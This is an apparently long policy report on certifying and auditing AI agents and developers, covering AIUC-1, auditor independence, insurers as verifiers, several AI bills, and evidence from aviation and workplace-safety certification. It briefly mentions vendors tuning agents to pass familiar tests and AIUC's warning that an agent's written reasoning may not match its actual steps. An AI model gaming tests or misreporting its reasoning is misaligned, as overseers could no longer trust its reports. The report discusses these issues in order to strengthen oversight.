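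Such an audit can reveal that nobody is responsible for approving a risky change, which a test of the current agent would miss. But the audit doesn't require anyone to test the agent by attacking it, so a company can follow its procedures and still release a product that leaks customers' data.

A behavioural test has the opposite weakness. It may catch the leak, but a good result is only weak evidence that the company will notice the next fault. Vendors can also tune an agent to pass familiar tests, which AIUC tries to limit by updating its simulated attacks as new research appears.

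In practice AIUC-1 mixes the two. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has also written about earlier certificates, including SOC 2, warns buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society areas. His warning seems only partly right for safety, where three requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. It is fully justified for the two society requirements, which require vendors to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse.

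Many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work, but AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that this text may not match the steps the system took. AIUC recommends relying instead on records of what the agent did, such as the tools it used, the permissions it had and the approvals it received. An auditor can check those records against the systems the agent acted on.

Zeltser advises buyers to ask for both certificates, and Schellman, which audits against AIUC-1, calls them complementary. Asking for both is sensible for a bank buying an agent that can move money. A small vendor with one low-risk agent may spend more on two audits than the certificates are worth. If it chooses only one, the behavioural test seems better.

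### Certifying a product or a company

IOSA applies to an airline as a whole, so the airline can't submit its newest planes and leave out the rest. AIUC-1 applies to an agent, and Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools, data flows and uses fall within the audit.

A vendor could therefore certify a simple agent that answers questions and advertise the badge while selling another agent that can move money. Even an honest vendor can mislead buyers unintentionally, because a buyer who sees the logo on a website may assume it applies to everything the company sells. Schellman's suggestion to begin with the riskiest agent would help, but vendors don't have to follow it.

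AIUC has since proposed definitions to the Financial Stability Board. An "agent" would be a component that can choose and carry out actions towards a goal with some autonomy. An "agentic system" would be the agent together with its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and human supervisors. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether this larger system is under proper control.

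It also suggests that each assessment record should identify the configuration tested, the limits on its use, the version of the criteria, and any open problems. These recommendations were for banks, but AIUC-1 certificates would be more useful if the same details were public for each one. A buyer could then quickly check whether a certificate covers the agent being sold.

Certifying whole companies would stop vendors from submitting only their best product, but auditors might look at each product only briefly. A compromise is to certify individual products and require vendors to submit every agent above a stated level of risk, such as any that can spend money or read medical records.

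### Fixed or frequently revised requirements

AIUC can revise its standard every quarter. In early 2026 it merged two requirements into others, and the July release covers details such as whether agents leave passwords in the code they write. Frequent changes make sense because attackers keep finding new ways to trick agents, whereas a standard for roofing nails can stay the same for years.

Frequent changes to a standard make certificates harder to compare. Two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements, and an insurer with a year of claims would have to work out whether lower losses came from better vendors or a stricter standard. One solution is to keep the requirements stable for a year or two and change only the attacks used in testing.

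A standard can be out of date even if it is revised often. In the July 2026 release, AIUC suggests that testers draw on a US government list of attack types from 2023. The government published a newer edition in March 2025, which AIUC cites elsewhere in the same release.

Changes to the product may matter more than changes to the standard. A vendor could pass a quarterly test, replace the underlying model the next day and sell an almost untested agent for three months. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to name someone who approves such changes, for example when test performance shifts by 10 percent, but it doesn't explicitly require the vendor to tell AIUC about them.

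AIUC recommended a stronger rule to the Financial Stability Board, under which changes such as a new model, tool or permission would trigger a fresh assessment of the parts they affect. A certification scheme could adopt this rule and add a reporting deadline, just as IATA gives airlines 30 days to report an accident.

### Harms that the product certificate leaves out

About 100 security executives from large companies meet every six weeks to help shape AIUC-1, according to TBPN Digest. They are potential buyers of agents, so the standard's focus on harm to buyers is unsurprising. For example, it requires a plan for false outputs that cause "substantial customer financial loss", but no similar plan for losses to strangers.

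AIUC-1's largest gaps concern the underlying model, which an agent vendor usually rents from another company. The table compares what the standard requires of the vendor with what it leaves unchecked.

| Harm | What the vendor has to do | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries | Limit queries and test defences on its own service | The model developer's service |
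| Someone steals the model's files from the developer | Review the developer's security, for example through its certificates | The developer's actual defences |
| The model helps with cyberattacks | Provide the developer's own test results; blocking misuse is optional | Whether those results are right |
| The model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Provide the developer's own test results; monitoring is optional | Whether those results are right |
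| A model causes harm inside the developer, before release | Nothing | The whole risk |

A vendor can reasonably object that it has no access to the developer's servers and no expertise in biological weapons. Asking it to test for these dangers would add cost and probably produce poor tests. But one developer's test results may support hundreds of certificates, and the scheme doesn't require an outsider to check them even once.

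The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes two kinds of outside assessment that could help. A confirmatory assessment examines how the developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. AIUC could require a confirmatory assessment of a developer's weapons tests, and each vendor would only need to obtain the result.

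### Audits of whole developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes auditing the developers themselves. Outside auditors would get secure access to unpublished company information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. In principle, these audits could address theft of model files, dangerous capabilities and risks from models used internally, which an audit of one agent can't cover.

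The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time. AAL-4 would involve continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

These levels describe how confident an outsider can be in the auditor's conclusions, which FedRAMP's levels do not. If two auditors both conclude that a developer protects its models well, an insurer should still give more weight to the one who had more access and time. Stating the level on the certificate would let the insurer see the difference.

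It is also harder to persuade developers to accept deeper audits. In the earlier example, a large developer stayed out partly because it feared what an audit might reveal, and that fear would grow with the auditors' access. An AIUC-1 vendor gives auditors access to one product for a few weeks, while a developer at the higher levels would have to give them access to much of the company, possibly all the time.

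### Passing evidence down the supply chain

Product certificates and developer audits would work better together if vendors could reuse the audit findings. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 17 June, aims to make that possible by turning international standards into detailed public specifications that assessors can test against.

Its 13 initial members include three of the largest AI developers, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The industrial companies Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and Omron also joined, as did the telecoms company Ericsson, the chip designer Arm and the card network Mastercard. The other three are the insurer Armilla AI, the testing company Nemko and Naaia, which helps companies comply with AI rules. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the aim is to make safety practices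 work across companies, countries and the supply chain.

The specifications will come in modules. A model developer would show that it meets the modules for its part of the chain. A company building an agent on the model could then reuse that evidence and assess only what it had added, such as tools and instructions. This could save as much duplicate work as the airlines' shared audit does, but any mistake in the developer's evidence would spread to every company that relied on it.

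Appia offers no commercial benefit of its own yet. Nemko Digital, part of one of the founding members, stresses that meeting the specifications is a technical result and doesn't by itself satisfy any law. Insurers may provide a commercial benefit. In *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, Dawson (2026) describes Armilla as the group's first insurer, but the launch announcement included no promise of cheaper cover.

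It also gave no date for the first specifications, and it is unclear how much of a developer's evidence an outsider will have to check before vendors can reuse it. If developers can pass down their own test results without an outside check, Appia will have the same gap as AIUC-1's requirements on cyberattacks and weapons, across a much larger part of the industry.

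## Decide who appoints, pays and licenses the auditors

A strict test is of little use if auditors don't want to report failures. In many certification schemes the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that reports a failure may lose the client.

Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual example. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating, which put competing agencies under pressure to be lenient, as Weil points out. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fall in house prices also surprised many people who had no conflict of interest, so leniency probably explains only some of the downgrades.

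### When leniency pays

An auditor that cares only about money will pass a client that deserves to fail when

*G > qL*

Here *G* is the profit the auditor would lose by failing the client, *q* is the chance that someone discovers the undeserved pass, and *L* is what the discovery would cost the auditor.

Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep it for five more years, so *G* is $10 million. Discovery would cost the auditor its licence and its other clients, worth $50 million. If an undeserved pass comes to light only after an accident, *q* might be 2 percent. The expected cost of leniency is then $1 million, and leniency pays. (All these figures are invented.)

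If someone rechecks a quarter of all audits and catches every undeserved pass among them, the auditor's expected cost of granting one rises to at least $12.5 million, so the auditor does better by being honest. Changing who appoints the auditor could work just as well, because failing the developer this year costs the auditor almost nothing if someone else will choose next year's auditor.

Most auditors also care about getting the answer right, and many would fail a client even if doing so hurt their own interests. But a developer that can choose its auditor only has to find one that wouldn't.

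Letting developers choose their auditors causes trouble even if every auditor is honest, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that tries all five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass, and it can hide any failures. A scheme can prevent this by making auditors register every engagement when it begins, including those the client later abandons.

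### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The regulator certified these auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. Roughly half of the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes:

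- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

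The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. A standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants. The average change was modest, and most of it came from the plants with the highest readings, but it is unusually direct evidence that a better audit can change what the audited firm does as well as what the report contains.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The regulator could already punish the worst polluters, for example by closing a plant. Truthful reports might have had much less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

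The rechecks in this design would be harder to copy for AI. A second team can repeat a chimney measurement, but it may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Rechecks would work best for specific tests, such as attempts to make an agent pay an unauthorised refund, as long as the vendor keeps a copy of the version the auditor tested.

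Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors. If only two organisations can audit a frontier developer, choosing between them at random won't achieve much, though central payment and rechecks would still help. A developer may have good reasons to refuse a particular auditor, such as one that works closely with a competitor. IATA's rule, which lets an airline reject one of the proposed auditors, seems a sensible compromise.

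### Competing private verifiers

Most current proposals for auditing AI developers rely on IVOs, the licensed private verifiers that CSIS also recommends. An early version of the idea appears in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into good rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. The regulators compete to find the best way to reach those outcomes.

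For example, a government might set a maximum rate of dangerous errors. One private regulator might then test finished products while another monitored them in use, and the government would keep licensing whichever regulators had methods that worked.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that opts in must show a private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it is protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it has wrongfully harmed) when a user misuses its model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victims could not sue the developer for that misuse. The protection wouldn't extend to civil rights or consumer protection law.

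Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies, because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. He also expects the bodies to help developers share safety research, which can breach antitrust law if the companies do it directly. Most importantly, he wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. He recognises that competition could become a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

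Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned his version into model legislation. Fathom argues that a law can't set the perfect rules in advance, but that a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will work. In its view, the government keeps the verifiers honest by revoking the licence of any whose work proves inadequate.

### Weil's objection

Weil thinks competition will instead make IVOs less rigorous. If developers choose and pay their IVOs, an IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and developers will seek out IVOs that do. He accepts that the fear of losing a licence gives IVOs some reason to be rigorous, but he expects the pressure from developers to be stronger.

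He also argues that relying on government licensing undermines the case for IVOs. To tell a lenient IVO from a good one, a public body would need enough expertise to question technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government could build such a body, it would have much less reason to hand the work to private verifiers.

This seems a little too strong, because a public body that rechecks one audit in ten needs far fewer experts than one that carries out all ten. In Gujarat, the rechecks were a fairly small part of the work. But Weil is right that a licence is weak protection by itself, since auditors in Gujarat also needed certification and most of the violations still went unreported. The threat to revoke a licence is also hard to believe when there are only two or three IVOs, because developers that are required to use an IVO might be left without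 an auditor.

### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would give the verifier's job to an insurer. He models this on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by car insurers that rates cars on measures such as how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers pay when their customers injure someone, so they want accurate ratings.

In his proposal, the law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess what it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer has released the model. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an outside firm that would answer to the insurer. The insurer would reassess the developer after a large change, such as a major new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. Developers that were hard to evaluate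 would pay more, giving them a reason to be open.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, which would be simpler than judging which models are safe. Weil adds that insurers should have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, because premiums won't reflect catastrophes too large for an insurer to pay for.

Under this proposal, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the insurer could also lose business by being strict. But unlike an auditor, the insurer pays for its mistakes whether or not anyone exposes them. If a fault raises the annual chance of a $200 million claim by three percentage points, it adds $6 million a year to the insurer's expected claims. An insurer making $2 million a year from the policy would insist on a repair or raise the premium, while an auditor earning that much would lose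 nothing from the fault unless someone blamed the audit.

Cyber insurers made money without checking their customers closely, which is a serious problem for this argument. Weil acknowledges that bearing the risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient. He wants policies to leave the developer with part of each loss, and insurers to hold enough capital to pay the claims they cover.

A scheme's designer can have the insurer appoint the auditor and pay it out of the premium, without waiting for a law. The auditor would then lose its client for being careless rather than strict. The Hartford boiler company similarly paid for inspections out of its premiums. The arrangement works only if the insurer bears enough of the losses to care about the result.

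### Applying the test to AIUC

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that accredited certification bodies issue ISO 42001 certificates and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, but no outside body has a comparable role for AIUC-1.

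One critic, Zack Korman, argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. With a stricter test, for example, AIUC could lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies. He notes that vendors choose their own AIUC-1 auditors, and that auditors in the older SOC market have competed by promising clients a "fast and easy" process.

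The founders reply that AIUC would bear losses itself. That would give it a stronger reason to be strict than the rating agencies had, since they did not have to repay investors when a security failed. Combining inspection with insurance isn't a fault in itself. The Hartford company did both, and few people would call it a captured auditor. But Hartford paid the claims, whereas AIUC relies at least partly on other insurers and has not published its share of the risk.

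If a certified agent caused a $10 million loss and AIUC paid half of it, AIUC would lose $5 million, probably more than it earned from that customer. If it paid 2 percent, it would lose $200,000, which a few years of fees might cover.

Zeltser's comparison leaves out an advantage of AIUC's design. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so vendors can't shop for a lenient tester. They can still choose a lenient auditor to review their documents, so shopping around mostly threatens the parts of the standard that rely on documents. The rigor of the tests depends on AIUC's own incentives.

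AIUC could answer much of the criticism without breaking up the business. It could publish the share of each loss it bears and let the insurers that cover the rest choose an outside firm to repeat some of the tests. It could also let a body that sells neither certificates nor insurance accredit the auditors.

### Four legislative efforts

California's SB 813 has changed a great deal since state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. The March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), so a court would assume a certified developer had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise.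 The January 2026 version would have created a state commission alongside the independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill.

The bill was still pending in July, when Weil wrote that it had failed. On 30 August it passed the Assembly by 67 to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the governor signed it on 9 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026). MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes the final version as a framework for independent assessments of AI's safety risks. Its summary mentions no immunity or presumption. McNerney said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

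Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 includes a pilot programme to evaluate independent third-party verification, which the Department of Consumer Protection will run (UConn, *2026 Legislative Session Summary*, 2026). The pilot could produce useful evidence, but only if the department records which companies each IVO turns down. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the model.

The federal FRONTIER Act would be much stricter. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was referred to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House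 floor.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. The company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

| Law | Status | Who chooses and pays the verifier | What a pass earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The developer, in the version Weil criticised | Immunity in the first draft, later a presumption of reasonable care; neither appears in MLex's summary of the final bill |
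| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Enacted in 2026 as a pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Some help in court, without a full shield |
| Virginia | Study by a state commission | Undecided | Undecided |
| Federal, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Compliance with a legal duty; the sponsors' summary lists no safe harbour |

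The auditor's independence matters more when certification gives developers a safe harbour, because people who are harmed may lose a claim if the auditor was too generous. Immunity would bar their claim completely, while a presumption of reasonable care would still let them win by showing that the developer was careless. If a scheme needs a legal benefit to attract firms, the presumption is the safer choice. It is safer still if developers lose it when their IVO loses its licence, because they would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient IVOs.

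### What the FRONTIER Act gets right and wrong

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves an IVO a lot of discretion.

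The developer couldn't make payment for the yearly audit depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. These rules are sensible, but the auditor's main incentive to be lenient remains, because a developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and still hire someone else the next year.

The rules for IVOs contain some better protections:

- The IVO reports at least every six months and sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes to the final report before the government sees it.
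- The department can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings.
- An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

The power to order extra assessments could work like the rechecks in Gujarat. But the bill lets the department decide when to order them, and an IVO that expects a recheck only after an incident has less reason to be careful. The department could announce that it will repeat part of a random sample of assessments every year.

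The bill also requires the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified fail to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by proving that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to write problems down, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

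The largest weakness is that IVOs would have almost no legal liability. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Without some limit on liability, few organisations might agree to assess frontier models, since one claim could bankrupt them. But this limit is very generous and leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment. Weil, by contrast, wants verifiers to pay when they are wrong.

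The verification rules don't stop a developer from switching IVOs after a critical report. The department could add a restriction, because the bill requires it to write regulations on conflicts of interest and on IVOs' funding. It would also get outside advice from the GAO, which would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

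A small amendment could bring the bill closer to the Gujarat design. The bill already makes large frontier developers pay a registration fee to cover the cost of the register. Congress could raise the fee for the largest developers enough to fund their assessments, and let the Commerce Department choose and pay the IVOs. The developers would bear the same total cost but would lose their influence over the auditor.

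The bill would also bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for outside audits of catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's law might therefore lose some force if Congress passed the bill. That would be a reasonable exchange if auditors under the bill were more independent, but not if developers could choose the most lenient ones.

### Signs that an auditor has been captured

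The owner of a scheme can check an auditor's record for signs of leniency. A pass rate near 100 percent is an obvious warning sign, though it can have an innocent explanation. For example, airlines must fix any problems the audit finds before they join the IOSA registry, so every airline that joins has passed. The number of problems found on the first visit is more informative than the final result.

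Random assignment makes auditors' pass rates easier to compare. If other auditors fail 20 percent of firms on the first visit, an auditor with 20 randomly assigned clients has about a 1 percent chance of passing them all by luck. With five clients the chance is 33 percent, so a clean record is weak evidence. There are too few frontier developers for this comparison, so their regulator would have to rely on rechecks. Scores that cluster just above the pass mark are also suspicious, as were the pollution readings in Gujarat that clustered just below the legal limit.

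Another warning sign is firms switching auditors after a bad report, especially if several move to the same one. US stock exchange rules and securities law require a listed company that changes its financial auditor to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. An AI scheme could require the same, and have the new auditor read the old one's report before starting work.

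A scheme that never withdraws a certificate probably isn't checking firms closely. Responsible Care's lack of expulsions was a similar sign. But the number of formal withdrawals can understate how strict a scheme is, because firms that expect to fail may leave quietly, much as airlines dropped doubtful codeshare partners before the FAA could object. A scheme should therefore publish how many firms it has refused, suspended and removed, how many let their certificates lapse during an investigation, and how many auditors have lost their accreditation.

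## Measure whether certification made firms safer

Even when a scheme has a strict standard and honest auditors, certified firms can have fewer accidents than uncertified ones without certification having prevented any. Certified firms often do have fewer accidents, and scheme owners like to advertise the difference.

### Improvement, selection and reporting

A certification scheme has improved safety only if certified firms have fewer accidents than they would have had without it. Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful and have two accidents a year each, and the other half are careless and have six. Only the careful firms seek certification, because they already meet most of the standard. Certified firms then have a third as many accidents as the others through a selection effect, even though no firm has changed its behavior.

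Differences in reporting can also make certified firms look safer than they are, for example if a no-claims rebate leads them not to disclose small accidents. But many standards require better logs, and a firm that starts counting its incidents properly will seem to have more of them.

An insurer can benefit from a selection effect because it mainly needs to know which customers are safer. A buyer choosing between two vendors can benefit too, but a government that wants fewer accidents benefits much less. The effect also disappears if the scheme becomes compulsory, because the careless firms then have to join.

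Researchers have several ways to tell these explanations apart, some much better than others.

| Design | What it compares | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Certified and uncertified firms in the same year | Selection and reporting |
| Before and after | The same firms before and after certification | Industry-wide trends; firms that join after an unusually bad year |
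| Matched difference-in-differences | The change at certified firms and the change at similar uncertified firms | Differences nobody recorded, such as a new manager who cares about safety |
| Instrumental variable | Firms that some outside pressure made more likely to join, and firms without that pressure | The pressure may affect safety directly |
| Random entry | Firms admitted now and firms that a lottery told to wait | Reporting; too few accidents to compare |

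Suppose a difference-in-differences study finds that injuries fell by 30 percent at certified firms and by 10 percent at similar uncertified ones. The certified firms then have 22 percent fewer injuries than if they had followed the uncertified firms' trend.

None of these designs solves the reporting problem by itself. Researchers also need an outcome that a firm can't easily hide, such as a death, or one that somebody else records.

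### What the airline figures show

Airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and airlines outside it had 2.55, according to IATA (2026). IATA put the rates for 2024 at 0.92 and 1.70. The unregistered airlines' rate rose from 1.8 to 2.6 times the registered airlines' rate in a year, even though the registered airlines' rate also rose slightly. In its June fact sheet, IATA says the gap since 2005 has been almost threefold and that this demonstrates that global standards improve safety.

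These are simple comparisons, and the two groups of airlines probably differ in ways unrelated to the audit. In 2025 turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86, and those in North Asia had 0.16. Suppose, for illustration, that turboprops made 5 percent of registered airlines' flights and 26 percent of the others'. Even if the audit achieved nothing, registered airlines would have about 1.2 accidents per million flights and the others about 1.8.

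IATA's other figures for 2025 make it possible to look inside the registered group. The rate was 1.32 for all airlines, 0.72 for IATA members and 3.09 for non-members. Members have to be on the registry, so registered airlines consist of the members plus some airlines outside IATA. The rate for that second group follows in four steps:

1. Let *s* be registered airlines' share of all flights. Then 0.98*s* + 2.55(1 − *s*) = 1.32, so *s* = 1.23/1.57 = 78.34 percent.
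2. Let *m* be IATA members' share. Then 0.72*m* + 3.09(1 − *m*) = 1.32, so *m* = 1.77/2.37 = 74.68 percent.
3. Registered airlines outside IATA made the remaining 3.66 percent of flights, or about 1.4 million of the year's 38.7 million.
4. Per million flights by all airlines, registered airlines had 0.98 × 0.7834 = 0.768 accidents, and members had 0.72 × 0.7468 = 0.538. The difference is 0.230, and 0.230/0.0366 gives about 6.3 accidents per million flights.

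Registered airlines outside IATA had a higher accident rate than unregistered airlines. The published rates are given to only two decimal places, and allowing for rounding gives a range of about 5.7 to 7.2. The range narrows further because accident counts must be whole numbers, and only one way of dividing the year's 51 accidents fits all the rates.

| Group, 2025 | Share of flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
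|---|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 75% | 21 | 0.72 |
| Registered airlines outside IATA | 4% | 9 | About 6 |
| Unregistered airlines | 21% | 21 | 2.55 |

Chance creates much more uncertainty than rounding. The registered group outside IATA had only nine accidents in one year, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12. If the registered and unregistered groups outside IATA were equally safe, the registered group would have nine or more of their 30 combined accidents about 3 percent of the time by chance.

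The calculation also assumes that every member is registered. IATA says all members "capable of being IOSA-audited" are registered, so there may be a few exceptions. If unregistered members made 1 percent of all flights and were as safe as other members, the estimate would fall to about 5.

The same calculation doesn't work for 2024, probably because IATA revised that year's data after publishing the two registry rates. IATA now gives a rate of 1.42 for all airlines, which would mean that registered airlines made only 36 percent of flights. It also gives a rate of 1.11 for its members, which make nearly all of the registered airlines' flights, so the registered airlines' rate could hardly have been 0.92.

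Fatal accidents are even less informative because they are so rare. Registered airlines had none in 2023. In 2024 IATA's measure of fatality risk was higher for members than for airlines as a whole, and in 2025 it was less than half as high.

The 2025 figures suggest that most of IOSA's apparent advantage comes from the kind of airline that belongs to IATA. The audit may still have improved safety. The registered airlines outside IATA may fly older aircraft on more difficult routes, and they might have been less safe without the audit.

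No independent study appears to have tracked airlines' safety before and after registration against a suitable comparison group. IATA could make such a study possible by releasing the date each airline first registered. The best test would focus on members that registered only because IATA made registration compulsory in 2006, since their registration is less likely to reflect improvements already under way.

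### A Canadian certificate with a rebate

The Certificate of Recognition (COR) is a closer model for a scheme with an insurance benefit. Employers in several Canadian provinces earn it by setting up a safety management system and passing an audit. In British Columbia, the public injury insurer WorkSafeBC began using it in construction in 2003 and extended it to all industries by 2006. Certified employers can get 10 percent of their base premium back.

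Early research on COR certification found that certified employers had lower rates of serious injuries. Chris McLeod, who led the research, said the audit was good at identifying safer firms but the study couldn't show whether it made them safer, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*. Later studies compared changes over time and found that certified firms in British Columbia and Alberta reduced their lost-time injury rates by 12 to 14 percent more than uncertified firms did, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Injury rates also differed between firms with low and high audit scores, which gives insurers some support for basing premiums on the score.

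The strongest result comes from Ontario, where Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms with 310 similar uncertified ones and followed them between 2009 and 2020. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work fell by 28 percent relative to the comparison group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 37 percent. The rate of high-impact injuries fell by 20 percent. The rate of injuries that required no time off work didn't change.

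Certification may prevent serious injuries better than minor ones. But certified firms may also have become better at finding light duties for injured workers, which would move some injuries out of the lost-time category without preventing them. The fall in high-impact injuries makes it less likely that this reclassification is the whole explanation.

The benefit was greatest at large construction firms and at those certified recently. Macpherson and colleagues found no effect at small firms or outside construction, and they warn that unmeasured selection may explain part of the construction result. IHSA, which runs the certificate in Ontario, is less cautious and presents certification as a "guaranteed" way to make a workplace safer in *28% safer workplaces with COR®*.

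### Did the improvement come before the certificate?

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO 42001 for AI, it required certain procedures but didn't set a maximum accident rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. It found that workplaces that became certified were already safer than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced their injuries and illnesses by a further 20 percent.

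BSI, a certifier, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces and describes the result as conclusive proof. That seems too strong, because the researchers could match workplaces only on characteristics they could observe, and the injury figures come from employers' own records.

By contrast, a larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found almost no change in the relative risk of severe accidents after certification. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others. The certified workplaces already had a 14 percent lower risk two years before certification, and a 15 percent lower risk three years after it.

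Dyreborg and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Danish workplaces had been safer all along or had improved while preparing for the audit. If most of the improvement happens during preparation, as Nick Lacey suspected of IOSA, a study that begins measuring shortly before certification will miss it and make an effective scheme look useless. The baseline therefore has to start before firms begin to prepare, probably at least two years before certification.

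### Hospitals and Cyber Essentials

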